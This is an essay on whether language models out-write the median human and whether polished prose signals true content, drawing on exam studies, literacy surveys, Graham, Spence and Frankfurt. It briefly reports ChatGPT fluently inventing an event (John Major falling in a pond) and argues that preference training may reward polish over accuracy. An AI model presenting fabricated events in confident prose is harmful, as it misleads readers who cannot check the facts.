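# Whether large language models write better than the median human, and what that means for trusting what they write

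## What is being compared, and why prose quality bears on trust

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, then trained further to answer requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. A user who asks for a complaint letter, a school essay or a summary of a medical paper gets several hundred words of orderly prose within seconds, and the facts in it may be right or wrong.

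Readers have long treated good prose as a sign that its author knows the subject. Often they have little else to go on. Someone reading about a drug's side effects cannot rerun the trial, and an employer with a stack of cover letters cannot phone every referee. The essayist Paul Graham has gone further and argued that writing which sounds good is more likely to be right. Whether cheap machine prose spoils this habit depends on three questions that people tend to run together:

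- Does a model write better than a typical person?
- Among texts that people write, are the polished ones more often true?
- Among texts that models write, are the polished ones more often true?

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Even if models write better than nine people in ten, human engineers' well-written inspection reports could still be more reliable, on average, than their muddled ones. If models write slightly worse than most people, their prose could still be equally smooth in true and false answers, so readers could not use smoothness to tell them apart. Judging a text is hardest for a reader who does not know who or what wrote it, because the value of polish as evidence then depends on how closely it tracks truth in both human and machine writing, and on what share of the texts is machine-made.

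### How a model comes to write as it does

In the first stage of training, a language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the continuation the human author actually wrote more probable, and repeats this over an enormous collection of documents. Researchers call the result a base model. It writes by picking a probable next word or fragment, adding it to the text and repeating the process. This training favors true statements only indirectly, to the extent that the people who wrote the documents got things right.

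A base model continues documents but answers questions poorly, so developers next train it on requests paired with suitable answers (instruction training). Then comes preference training, in which raters compare answers and the model is rewarded for producing the kind they prefer. The raters can be people or AI models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) distinguishes OpenAI's method, which uses human feedback, from Anthropic's, which uses feedback from an AI.

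Preference training is the stage most relevant to trust. Raters can quickly see whether an answer is clear and well organised, but finding a wrong date or dosage takes work. From this procedure alone, one would expect the reward to follow polish more closely than accuracy, unless the developer pays for checking. However, developers also train models on mathematics and programming tasks where software can check the answer, which favours accuracy.

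The later stages of training change the prose too. Johndrow, in *Is It Human, or Is It AI?*, describes a Carnegie Mellon University study that gave models extracts from television scripts, academic articles and other genres, then compared the models' writing with human writing. Models with instruction training differed most from humans. *Benchmark of stylistic variation* likewise found that a base model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, came closest overall to human style. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) cites earlier work in which preference training made texts more alike. It also cites work in which human writers differed more from one another than any of them did from a model, so that models act as an "average" writer. "Average" here describes grammar, not the quality of the writing.

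All of these habits can change. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) tested the base and instruction-trained versions of a small Llama model on ten essay topics. The base version produced four em dashes in about 8,200 words, and the instruction-trained version produced none in about 9,200. These counts are tiny, but they fit the paper's claim that later training can strengthen or suppress the same underlying tendency. How an AI model writes depends partly on what its developer chose to reward.

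### Craft quality and polish

Craft quality means how well a text is written, in clarity, word choice, structure and rhythm, apart from whether its content is true. Polish is the part of craft visible on the surface, such as correct, smooth and well-organised prose. A polished text can still be poorly crafted. The Thing of Things blog post *AIs can beat human fiction writers* criticises a machine-written story that came top in a readers' vote. The story opens with a demon at a bus stop licking condensation off the glass "as if tasting the air for secrets". The grammar is fine and there are many similes, but the blogger's friends could not agree on what the demon was doing, and the images do not combine into anything meaningful. This is one critic's opinion, and the voters plainly did not share it, but it shows that someone reading closely can find a polished story badly written.

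Formal definitions of writing ability differ in how much they include content as well as craft. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which proposes tests for artificial general intelligence (roughly, a machine that matches people across all mental tasks), defines writing ability as writing with clarity of thought, organisation and good sentence structure. That is close to craft quality, although "clarity of thought" leans towards content. Marking schemes often include more content. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026) lists the five criteria in VALUE, a rubric (a written list of scoring criteria) for college work: context and purpose, content development, the conventions of the genre or discipline, sources and evidence, and control of syntax and mechanics. At least two of these concern content. Essays marked this way earn part of their score for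 what they say, so a study that found high-scoring essays to be more accurate would partly be counting content twice.

### Better than which median?

The median human writer is the person in the middle when everyone in some population is ranked by how well they write. AI researchers have used different populations, so a model could meet one standard and fail another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a framework, presented by Google DeepMind in 2023, that calls a system "Competent" when it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) used that framework's levels and rated the best models' short essays "Competent". But the median skilled adult presumably writes much better than the median adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Google researchers, proposes a representative sample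 of adults with at least upper secondary education. *A Definition of AGI* uses well-educated adults and sets the bar at 4 out of 6 on the writing section of the GRE, an American test for applicants to graduate school.

Three populations are worth keeping apart: all adults, people who write for school or work, and published authors.

There is hardly any direct evidence of how well adults in general write. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills* notes that standardised writing measures for adults have long been lacking, and that many common tests have no reference data past very early adulthood. The closest large source is the Survey of Adult Skills, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs every ten years. The OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* says the latest round, in 2022–23, covered 31 countries and economies.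 The average literacy score was 260 on a scale from 0 to 500, and the United States scored 258, according to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*. On average, 26% of adults scored at Level 1 or below, 31% at Level 2, 31% at Level 3 and about 12% at Levels 4 and 5, so the median adult is at Level 2. Adults at that level can find and understand information in longer texts with some distracting material, and draw inferences from one passage or from neighbouring ones.

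These figures measure reading. The OECD's *Measuring cognitive skills in the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* defines literacy as the ability to read written language. In one sample question, the respondent taps the sentence that gives the moisture level at which crackers go soft, and no one has to write a paragraph. The figures are therefore indirect evidence about writing, and probably work better as a rough upper limit on writing ability than as an estimate of it, because someone who can't follow a two-page text is unlikely to write a clear one, while many good readers write badly.

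The survey shows how much the choice of population matters. The OECD found that 61% of adults who did not complete upper secondary school fall below Level 2, compared with 30% of those who stopped after upper secondary or other non-university education and 13% of those with a tertiary qualification. The average score rises from about 207 (Level 1) in the least educated group to about 283 (Level 3) in the most educated.

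For people who write at school, there is a real writing test, but an old one. The last US national writing assessment to report full results took place in 2011, as part of the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). National samples of 24,100 eighth-graders and 28,100 twelfth-graders wrote on computers, with tasks that asked them (NCES's *Summary of Major Findings*) to persuade, to explain or to convey an experience. NCES's *The Nation's Report Card* (2012), from the National Center for Education Statistics, gives the results for twelfth-graders, most of them 17 or 18 years old:

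| Level | Share of twelfth-graders, 2011 |
|---|---|
| Below Basic | 21% |
| Basic | 52% |
| Proficient | 24% |
| Advanced | 3% |

The median student scored at the Basic level. NAGB (2012), the board that oversees the test, says students at or above Basic have "at least partial mastery" of what they need to communicate clearly in writing. Only the 27% at Proficient or above clearly showed that they could achieve the purpose of the piece.

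These figures have limits. Buckley, then head of the statistics centre, explained when presenting the results that each student wrote only two pieces. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences points out that the twelfth-grade sample leaves out students who had already dropped out, who would presumably have lowered the scores. People can also write better with more time than a test allows. David West Brown, one of the Carnegie Mellon researchers, observed that writers write "over and over" rather than once, and a report someone has redrafted for a manager may be much better than the same person's exam answer. The twelfth-graders of 2011 are also now in their early thirties, and no later test has recorded the practice they have had at work.

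A newer figure is not coming soon. NCES tested fourth- and eighth-graders in 2017 but never released the results. The students used tablets, whereas those tested in 2011 had used laptops, and eighth-graders on tablets did worse than those on laptops. NCES's *2017 Writing* explains that the centre could not tell whether the device or the students' skill was responsible. The American Academy reports that the NAEP schedule, which runs through 2033, has no writing test for any grade.

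Published authors and writers in training are a far stricter standard. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing, paid them $75 an excerpt and set no deadline. A model that loses to such writers may still write much better than the median adult, and one that beats them has very likely beaten the median adult too, at least on that kind of task. The qualification matters because professional writers are not necessarily good at every form. Thing of Things argued that the novelists in the demon contest lost largely because their very short stories were bad, and that very short fiction calls for different skills from novels.

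### How studies compare texts

A rubric scores each text separately, so a researcher can place a model's essay within a distribution of human ones. In a blind comparison, judges rate texts without knowing who wrote them, which removes any prejudice for or against machines. Chakrabarty and colleagues used the most common form, in which readers saw one human and one machine excerpt in random order and chose the better written one. The result depends on which human writers the model is compared with, and readers' preferences in literary fiction don't measure accuracy.

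Who votes also matters. Expert readers are trained or employed as writers, editors or critics, while lay readers have no literary training. The 516 lay readers in this study all had college degrees, which by the OECD's figures puts them, as a group, above the average adult in reading, so lay readers are not necessarily typical readers.

Many studies report preferences as odds. If readers choose the machine text 65 times in 100, the odds of choosing it are 65 to 35, or about 1.86. The odds of choosing the human text are 35 to 65, or about 0.54. The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second, or about 3.45. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means readers preferred the human text.

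| Machine text chosen, out of 100 | Odds of choosing it | Odds ratio, machine to human |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 65 | 1.86 | 3.45 |
| 80 | 4.00 | 16.00 |

In a two-way choice, the odds ratio is the odds squared, so it makes preferences look larger than they are. One of the odds ratios in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study is 1.87. Someone who mistook that for plain odds would conclude that readers chose the machine about 65 times in 100, but the study's estimate is 58. Published odds ratios usually come with a 95% confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data. If that range includes 1, the study has not shown a preference either way.

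Every such number also applies to a particular model at a particular time. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the strongest public models of December 2026 are newer than those in most published comparisons. It is safe to assume that today's models at least match older ones in general ability, but less safe to assume this for prose, because *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* interprets earlier research as suggesting that gains in fluency may have reduced variety of vocabulary and style. Results can also differ for the same model, depending on how it is used. Chakrabarty and colleagues used GPT-4o both prompted, with only instructions and sample passages, and fine-tuned, with further training on one author's books, and expert readers reversed their verdict between the two.

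## The argument that good writing is a sign of right content

How well models write matters for trust only if good prose goes with right content. Graham (2025) argues that it does. Writing can be good because its sentences flow or because its ideas are right, and Graham thinks the two are closely tied. His reason is that, however hard he works on his prose, he never has to choose between the sentence that sounds best and the one that expresses the idea best.

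Graham uses "right" to mean more than true. An author gets the ideas right by drawing the conclusions that matter most and taking each one to the right level of detail, so an accurate list of trivia would fail. This makes the claim harder to test than it looks, because a fact-checker can mark a date as wrong but has no agreed list of which conclusions matter most. A study of factual accuracy therefore tests only part of his claim.

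### How revising for sound could improve the ideas

Graham got the idea some thirty years ago, while laying out the pages of his first book. When a section ran one line longer than the page, he rewrote it to make it a line shorter. The constraint was arbitrary, but he always liked the new version better. He compares the effect to shaking a bin of different objects. Random shakes pack the objects more tightly, because gravity keeps them from packing more loosely. Similarly, he argues, writers' dislike of falsehood keeps them from accepting a less true version when they rework an awkward passage, so any change in the ideas has to be an improvement.

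This analogy depends mostly on gravity. Random rewriting would spoil a text at least as often as it helped. The gain comes from rejecting the worse versions, and authors can reject a less true version only if they can tell that it is less true. A pharmacist rewording a paragraph about dosages will notice when a new phrasing changes the dose, but someone bluffing could reword it twenty times and keep the mistake. If rewriting does improve ideas, it should work much better for people who already know their subject, which Graham does not discuss. He does admit in a note that a huge constraint, such as alternating one- and two-syllable words, would make the ideas suffer.

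Smooth text is also easier for its author to check. Graham rereads parts of an essay 50 or 100 times to see whether anything feels wrong, and the less effort the reading takes, the easier it is to notice when something does. This is plausible for an author looking for faults. It is less obvious for a reader who isn't looking for them, and who may miss an error because the sentence is easy to read.

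Graham's boldest claim is that prose that sounds good is inherently more likely to be right, even apart from how it helps the writer revise. He argues that the rhythm of good prose has to match its ideas, so simple ideas can be stated plainly but subtle ones need longer sentences to bring out their implications. An essay is a cleaned-up train of thought, so when its rhythm is off, the thought may be off too. Graham reports that this happened in the paragraph where he explains it. An earlier draft repeated several phrases from the previous paragraph, which irritated him each time he reread it, and when he finally fixed the repetition he found a problem in the underlying ideas.

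That is the only specific revision in the essay where he traces an awkward sentence to a mistake in his thinking, and he doesn't print the earlier draft. The rest of his evidence is one experienced writer's account of his own habits. The account may well be accurate, but it doesn't show how large the effect is, or whether an hour spent on rhythm improves an argument more than an hour spent looking for counterarguments.

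A Hacker News discussion of the essay, also titled *Good Writing* (2025), contains a simpler version of the argument. One commenter suggested that people who write well go through many drafts, and that each draft improves both the prose and the main point. On this account, polished prose is a sign that the writer spent time on the text, and readers can rely on that sign as long as there is no quicker way to produce polished prose.

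### Honest authors and ideas worked out on the page

Graham limits his claim to writing that people use to develop ideas. If someone builds a machine or runs an experiment and then writes a paper about it, the ideas are mostly in the work, so the paper can be badly written and still right. He says the same of textbooks and popular surveys, whose authors describe other people's ideas. These exceptions cover a large share of the texts that readers most need to judge, such as trial reports, engineering inspections and encyclopedia entries, and much of what people ask language models to write. His argument therefore gives no reason to trust a summary of a drug's side effects because it reads well.

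Graham also considers the objection that a smooth liar can write something beautiful and false. He agrees, but says the liar has to begin by almost believing the falsehood. The result is a well-formed train of thought that starts from a false premise. His example is that immigrants really would be taking our jobs if the number of jobs in a country were fixed. He therefore claims only that better-sounding writing is more likely to be internally consistent, and that if the writer is honest, "internal consistency and truth converge."

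Honesty is not enough to make consistency and truth converge. Someone who sincerely believes that the number of jobs is fixed could write a consistent, well-paced essay that is wrong. Honest astronomers wrote careful accounts of a sky that turned around the Earth for well over a thousand years. Revision can expose a false belief that clashes with something else the author knows, but not one that fits everything else the author believes. Graham's argument requires authors to be honest and to start from mostly true premises, and it depends heavily on the second condition.

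### Whether clumsy writing is usually wrong

Graham thinks that clumsy writing usually gets the ideas wrong, but that we can't safely assume beautiful writing is true.

People who write in a second language are the most obvious counterexample to this argument. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Good Writing* agreed that the best papers tend to be better written, but often saw great ideas in poor English from non-native speakers, and thought the link was weakening as a result. Haste also causes bad prose. A site engineer who types "crack in nr 4 beam, dont load it" has written badly but is very probably right. Another commenter brought up Kant and Hegel, whose style critics have long faulted but whose work people still study two centuries later.

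These cases do not all damage the argument equally. The engineer saw the crack before writing the message, so it falls under Graham's exception for ideas that come from somewhere other than the writing. Hegel is a poor test because people don't agree on what he got right. Second-language authors are a stronger counterexample, since many of them do develop their ideas as they write. The best defence in the thread is that the process matters rather than a talent for phrasing, because someone who has worked an idea through knows which questions readers will ask and which answers will satisfy them. But that supports a narrower rule than Graham's. It suggests that readers should worry about a muddled order of points or a missing step, and should mostly forgive wrong prepositions and stiff rhythm.

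### Prose as a costly signal

Good prose could be evidence of good ideas even if writing it never improved anyone's ideas. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence published a theory of how employers learn about job applicants whose ability they cannot see. In his main example, education, schooling need not make anyone better at the job. Employers can still learn from it who is able, because schooling takes able people less effort or time, so only they find it worth getting.

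The same reasoning applies to an application letter. Suppose a careful, well-informed letter brings its author $100 in extra pay. A competent applicant can write it in two hours, which she values at $40. An incompetent one has to look everything up and start again several times, which takes time he values at $200. She writes the letter and he doesn't, so an employer who receives one learns that the sender is competent. If a program can write the letter for a dollar, both applicants will send one, and the employer can no longer use it to tell them apart. Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse* takes from evolutionary theory the general rule that a signal stays reliable only if it is harder for fakers to produce than for honest senders. He reports that on freelancer.com, the quality of a worker's proposal stopped predicting who got the job once language models arrived.

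This account covers cases that Graham leaves out, such as lab reports and cover letters, and it covers liars too, provided that faking is hard enough. It is also more fragile, because the inference loses its basis once good prose takes little effort to produce. The process Graham describes is not harmed in the same way, since an author who rereads a paragraph 50 times still gets whatever benefit that brings. But a reader can no longer tell that author's essay from one that took ten seconds.

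### The orator and the doctor

A much older argument holds that the inference was weak even when fine speech was hard to produce. In Plato's *Gorgias*, written in the fourth century BC, the famous rhetoric teacher Gorgias boasts that if an orator and a doctor competed before a city's assembly for the post of physician, the assembly would pick the orator. Socrates gets him to agree that the orator is more convincing only to a crowd of people who don't know medicine, because doctors would not be fooled. Gorgias also agrees that the orator doesn't know medicine either. So before an ignorant audience, a person without knowledge can be more convincing than a person who has it.

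Gorgias finds it very convenient that someone can learn only rhetoric and be a match for all the professionals. He also insists that when a pupil misuses rhetoric, people should blame the pupil and not the teacher, just as they should not blame a boxing teacher for a pupil who hits the wrong people.

Spence's theory helps to explain why the orator succeeds. Rhetoric took years to learn, but it was no easier for people who knew medicine, and a skill that is equally hard for the knowledgeable and the ignorant to acquire cannot separate them. The step about the crowd also matters, because it means that the same speech can be a fair guide for one listener and a useless one for another. A doctor would notice a missing distinction or a treatment that makes no sense, but the people who most need a sign of knowledge have only the delivery to go by. Plato's argument does not establish how often this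 happens, because it starts from an orator who knows no medicine. It is compatible with a city where most good speakers know what they are talking about.

### Writing without regard for truth

Plato's orator may be indifferent to the truth rather than lying. The philosopher Frankfurt tried to define that attitude in *On Bullshit*, an essay first published in 1986. He imagines a Fourth of July speaker going on about the divine guidance of America's founders. The speaker is trying to seem patriotic, not to give the audience false beliefs about history. For Frankfurt, the essence of bullshit is this "indifference to how things really are". Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to avoid it, a bullshitter can ignore it.

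Bullshit can still be true. The New Republic's *ON BULLSHIT* quotes Frankfurt's remark that the bullshitter fakes things but does not necessarily get them wrong. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing. indi.ca's *How ChatGPT Is A Bullshit Artist* quotes his line that the fault is "not what it is like, but how it was made."

Bullshit can also be well crafted, which is a serious difficulty for Graham's argument. Frankfurt concludes that it need not be sloppy. Advertising, public relations and politics employ very skilled craftsmen who use market research, opinion polls and psychological tests to get every word exactly right. They revise as hard as any essayist, but they reject drafts that sell less well, while Graham expects writers to reject changes that make a passage less true. Repeated revision brings a text closer to whatever the reviser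 is selecting for.

In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, applied Frankfurt's idea to ChatGPT. Their main argument is that it produces statements without concern for whether they are true, whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it can't intend to convey truths. If it has some, they come from its design, which is meant to produce text that people find convincing. They call this "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead people about what one is up to. Frankfurt treated that intention as essential, and Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes him saying that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise". The Glasgow philosophers think ChatGPT may also produce the hard kind, but admit that this depends on disputed views about minds.

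They also object to the word "hallucination", the usual term for a false statement that a model presents as fact, because it suggests that a process that normally perceives the world has gone wrong. In their view, a model produces true and false sentences in the same way, so nothing has gone wrong when it produces a false one. If so, one would expect its false sentences to be as well written as its true ones.

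Fisher (2024) replies that models can bullshit but do not have to. She doubts that a mindless program can be indifferent to what it says, since on the usual view saying something takes intentions. She therefore defines bullshitting by procedure instead of attitude, so that a model bullshits when it responds to a request for facts with a statement it has not assessed for truth or falsity. Plain next-word prediction meets this definition, but a system that compares its draft with outside sources before releasing it does not.

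Fisher's example is a made-up event. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell in a pond. ChatGPT described a garden party in summer 1992, a misstep, a crowd of photographers and Major's good-natured smile as he climbed out. When she asked again in November, it replied that no such event was on record. It seemed to her that the program had begun checking its answers, though she adds that other users were still getting false stories. Both answers are fluent and orderly, and a reader who knew nothing about Major could not have told from the style which was true.

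Fisher notes that a system can pass her test and still be wrong because its sources may be poor, just as people who trust bad newspapers say false things without bullshitting. Her definition classifies systems by how they work, which is useful for engineers, but it leaves open how often readers should believe them.

Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, rejects the charge altogether. Routledge argues that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, and that the concept loses its point without one. An actor rehearsing a script doesn't care whether the lines are true, but nobody accuses the actor of bullshit. Routledge also denies that models are indifferent to truth in any useful sense, because they can track it indirectly. A compass responds only to a magnetic field, yet it helps people find north. Similarly, the most probable word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is the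 one that makes the sentence true. In a longer journal article, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025), Routledge argues that earlier replies, including Fisher's, either fail to address the Glasgow argument on its own terms or answer only part of it.

The compass is a good comparison partly because compasses are imperfect. A reader commenting on Routledge's article pointed out that a compass points to magnetic north and becomes more erratic closer to the geographic pole. Next-word prediction should likewise be reliable where thousands of documents agree, as they do about *Romeo and Juliet*, and unreliable on an obscure statute or a minor politician's career. The Glasgow account also looks too simple for models whose training includes tasks with checkable answers. The accuracy of such models has to be tested, and calling their output "bullshit" does not help much with that.

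### What polish is worth in numbers

An example with invented figures shows how machine prose could change what readers learn from polish. Suppose that half of all texts on a subject are right, and that among those written by people, 60% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones are polished. Out of 200 human texts, 90 would then be polished, 60 of them right and 30 wrong. A reader who sees that a human text is polished can therefore raise their estimate of the chance that it is right from 50% to 67%.

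The likelihood ratio is how often a sign appears when a claim is right, divided by how often it appears when a claim is wrong. Here the sign appears with 60% of right claims and 30% of wrong ones, so the ratio is 2. Multiplying the odds that a claim is right before reading by this ratio gives the odds after reading, so even odds become 2 to 1.

Now suppose that a model polishes 95% of its right texts and 95% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 95, or 1, so a polished text from the model still has a 50% chance of being right. If a reader has 200 human texts and 200 model texts and cannot tell them apart, 280 of the 400 are polished, and 155 of those, or 55%, are right. Polish has lost most of its value as evidence, although the human authors write as they did before.

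Everything so far assumes that the model's base rate, the share of its texts that are right, is 50%, but it can be much higher. If it is 80%, a reader who knows that a text came from the model should be 80% confident that it is right, however polished it is. That reader could reasonably trust the text more than a polished human one, which warrants only 67% confidence.

| Source of the texts | Right overall | Right among polished texts | Right among unpolished texts |
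|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 67% | 36% |
| Model, right half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Even mixture of these two | 50% | 55% | 38% |
| Model, right 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Even mixture of people and the 80% model | 65% | 76% | 40% |

In the last row, polish raises the chance that a text in the mixture is right from 65% to 76%, even though it is unrelated to accuracy within the model's texts. This is partly because a polished text is more likely to have come from the model, which is more accurate than the people. The effect can also reverse. If the model were right only 10% of the time, polished texts in an even mixture would be right 28% of the time and unpolished ones 34%, so polish would be weak evidence that a text was wrong.

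The same arithmetic applies to Graham's claim that clumsy writing is usually wrong. In the example, 36% of the unpolished human texts are right, which fits the claim. But the claim holds only where mistakes are common to begin with. If 80% of the human texts were right and the authors' habits stayed the same, about 70% of the clumsy ones would be right. Clumsiness would still lower the odds that a text is right, but a reader who threw out every clumsy text would mostly be throwing out good information.

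### Four things a counterexample could refute

A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Good Writing* offered language models as a "possible counterpoint" to Graham's essay, since they are so good at writing plausible ideas that are wrong. Whether they refute Graham depends on how his claim is read.

Graham never claimed that everything well written is right, and he concedes that eloquent frauds exist. A single polished falsehood would disprove such a law, whether it was the story of Major and the pond or the work of a fraud from before computers. Language models therefore add nothing new to this objection.

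If the argument is about a tendency among texts, a thousand polished errors from ChatGPT would not refute it, just as a thousand tall women would not refute the claim that men are taller on average. Testing it requires comparing the share of polished texts among the right ones with the share among the wrong ones, for a stated mixture of human and machine writing. Model text can refute the tendency for such a mixture if there is enough of it and its polish is unrelated to its accuracy, but it cannot show that the tendency never held among human authors. To test that, another commenter in the thread proposed using court testimony that outside evidence later confirmed or contradicted, scientific papers that other researchers could or could not reproduce, and old predictions by stock pundits. The people rating the prose would have to do so without knowing how things turned out. A further commenter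 suspected that the whole link is a cognitive bias, in which readers think a text is well put because they already agree with it. If so, a test with informed raters would only measure that bias.

Graham's fallback claim is that if a writer is honest, consistency leads to truth. A model's output is poor evidence against this. If Hicks and his colleagues are right, ChatGPT is neither honest nor lying, so the claim does not cover it. To refute the claim, a critic would need to show that sincere people who write well and consistently are wrong at least as often as sincere people who write badly. Old forecasts would also suit this test, because most forecasters presumably believe what they predict, and we can now check whether they were right. The claim may become relevant to models when a person honestly passes on a model's text, believing every word, without having done any of the work that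 was supposed to bring consistency and truth together.

On the remaining reading, Graham is claiming that authors improve their ideas when they revise for sound. Text that a model produced in a single pass has no bearing on this claim, because it involved no revision. To test the claim, researchers could ask one group of writers to revise an essay for rhythm, another to cut it by a tenth, and a third to look for mistakes. Judges would then compare the ideas in each version, ideally from a plain list of the claims so that the prose could not sway them. Model text can, however, refute an assumption that readers often add to Graham's account, that good-sounding prose must have come from someone who worked the ideas out. A few clear counterexamples are enough, because the assumption is that such prose cannot be produced any other way.

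### Whether model prose is good in Graham's sense

Graham's defenders can answer that model prose isn't good in his sense. Its sentences are even and grammatical, but he asks for a rhythm that follows a train of thought, and a model may produce a pleasing rhythm without one. The story about the demon at the bus stop would be an example, and trained readers' complaints about model prose give the reply some support. A Hacker News commenter made a related point by citing the Italian writer Giuseppe Pontiggia's line that the Swedish Academy awards two prizes every year: one goes to the winner, and the other is not awarded to Borges. The line is memorable because of its idea, and smoothing a dull sentence would not have produced it.

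This reply can easily become circular. If critics call a polished text "not really good" whenever it turns out to be wrong or machine-written, no example could count against Graham's claim. Knowing the source also affects how people judge a text, and those who are sure they can recognise machine prose never find out about the machine texts they took for human. The reply is worth something only if judges rate the writing before they learn who wrote it and whether it is accurate. Even if it passes that test, it helps only readers who can tell natural rhythm from mere smoothness.

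### Delegated writing and machine revision

Many writers conclude from arguments like Graham's that nobody should hand writing to a model, because writing is a form of thinking. They reason that a writer who can't get a transition to work may discover that the two points don't belong next to each other. A model given the same outline will supply a smooth transition, which hides the fault. Checking the result doesn't replace writing it, because a reader will accept an approximate word where an author would have had to choose one. For example, someone skimming a paragraph about AI chip smuggling probably won't question the word "compact", but an author who stops over it may realise that smugglers usually move whole servers, which aren't compact.

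The argument is strongest for essays and analysis, where the author doesn't yet know what to conclude. It is weaker for a technical specification whose decisions are already made, or for a researcher with sound results and poor English, which are roughly the cases Graham exempts. It also mainly concerns what the human author loses, and a text can be right even if the person who sent it learned nothing.

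It is less clear whether Graham's argument applies to a model that revises its own work. Current systems can draft, reread, criticise and rewrite a text many times, much as Graham does, but they may lack his unwillingness to make a passage less true, which he compares to gravity. If the model, or a second model checking its work, selects whichever version reads better, each round will add polish and leave the errors in place, as it does for the advertisers in Frankfurt's essay. If each round compares the claims with sources and rejects versions that fail, revision could improve the content too. Fisher describes such a check, in which a system holds back its draft, compares it with existing online material, and removes or flags whatever doesn't fit. That would be closer to fact-checking than to fixing sentences that sound bad.

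Graham's own claim is more surprising, since he thinks that attention to sound alone turns up mistakes. Researchers could test this on a model by planting known errors in drafts, telling the model to make each draft a line shorter or to fix whatever sounds wrong, without mentioning accuracy, and counting the errors that remain after each round. If the errors fell faster than random deletions would explain, something like the process Graham describes would be at work in the model. If the prose improved but the errors stayed, the model would be revising without the benefit Graham describes, and its most heavily revised texts would be the hardest for a reader to judge.

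## Essays and exams marked against a rubric

Schools and universities mark ordinary people's writing every year, so exams come closest to testing models against a median writer. The median student is not the median adult, however. Researchers can give a model the same question students answered and have someone mark its answer by the same criteria.

### Early results

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the model's marks on dozens of exams, including the writing section of the GRE. GPT-4 scored 4 out of 6, about the 54th percentile of test takers, and the older GPT-3.5 got the same mark. By this measure, models had caught up with the median applicant to graduate school by March 2023, and had presumably already passed the median adult.

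GPT-4 did worse on two high-school exams in the same report. It scored 2 out of 5 on both Advanced Placement English Language and Composition (between the 14th and 44th percentiles) and Advanced Placement English Literature and Composition (between the 8th and 22nd). These exams mix essays with multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI published only the combined scores, so it is unclear how much the writing contributed to the poor results.

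In *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays*, Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023) doubted both the good and the bad marks that OpenAI's models had received for written answers. OpenAI had hired one or two contractors to mark the answers, did not report how closely they agreed, and never published the answers. It had also shown the models an example of a good human essay before they answered.

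In their own study, Herbold and colleagues took 90 student essays on topics such as whether schools should teach cooperation or competition. They asked two versions of ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for about 200 words on each topic, and German secondary-school teachers rated all the essays. Both versions scored higher than the students on every criterion, although their essays were about a quarter shorter. GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on logical structure, vocabulary and a few other criteria, a difference that the GRE mark had not shown.

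The students were easy to beat because they were writing in a second language and had posted their essays on a web forum to get help. The teachers were attending a training course about ChatGPT, so they knew that it had written some of the essays.

In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) did not tell the markers about the test. In summer 2023 they invented 33 students at the University of Reading and submitted 63 unedited GPT-4 scripts to five psychology exams, alongside 1,134 scripts from real students. Markers flagged four of the 63 for poor practice or misconduct. The rest averaged about half a degree class, or roughly five percentage points, above the students' scripts. Only 16% of the students' scripts beat the median GPT-4 grade in their exam.

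The result was reversed in the one final-year exam, where the machine essays scored near the bottom of the range. Scarfe and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have struggled with more abstract reasoning, but that exam included only three machine essays. The students sat all five exams at home with internet access, and the researchers think many of them used ChatGPT. If it improved their grades, the study understates GPT-4's lead over students working without AI.

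The larger problem for comparing prose is that these were psychology exams. In three of the five, which account for 46 of the 63 machine scripts, students wrote four answers of up to 200 words each. Someone who knows the material can do well on those without writing especially well.

### The Estonian school-leaving essays

The gap was much wider in an Estonian study, *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4.1 wrote 20 essays for a task that 764 twelfth-graders had faced in a trial exam in 2024. The rubric has nine criteria worth up to 3 points each. The model's essays averaged 26.95 points out of 27, and the students' averaged 13.95. Nineteen of the model's essays got full marks, and the other lost a point for spelling.

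Those two averages come from different markers, human assessors for the students' essays and GPT-4.1 for its own. When GPT-4.1 marked the students' essays too, it gave them an average of 18.2.

| Average out of 27 | Marked by people | Marked by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Students' essays | 13.95 | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1's essays | no marks | 26.95 |

Only scores from the same marker can be compared, so the lead is 8.75 points rather than 13. About a third of the apparent gap comes from switching to a more generous marker. Other models also differ in how generously they mark. In *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 marked the same 40 projects and ranked them similarly, but one gave an average of 25.4 out of 45 and the other 20.3.

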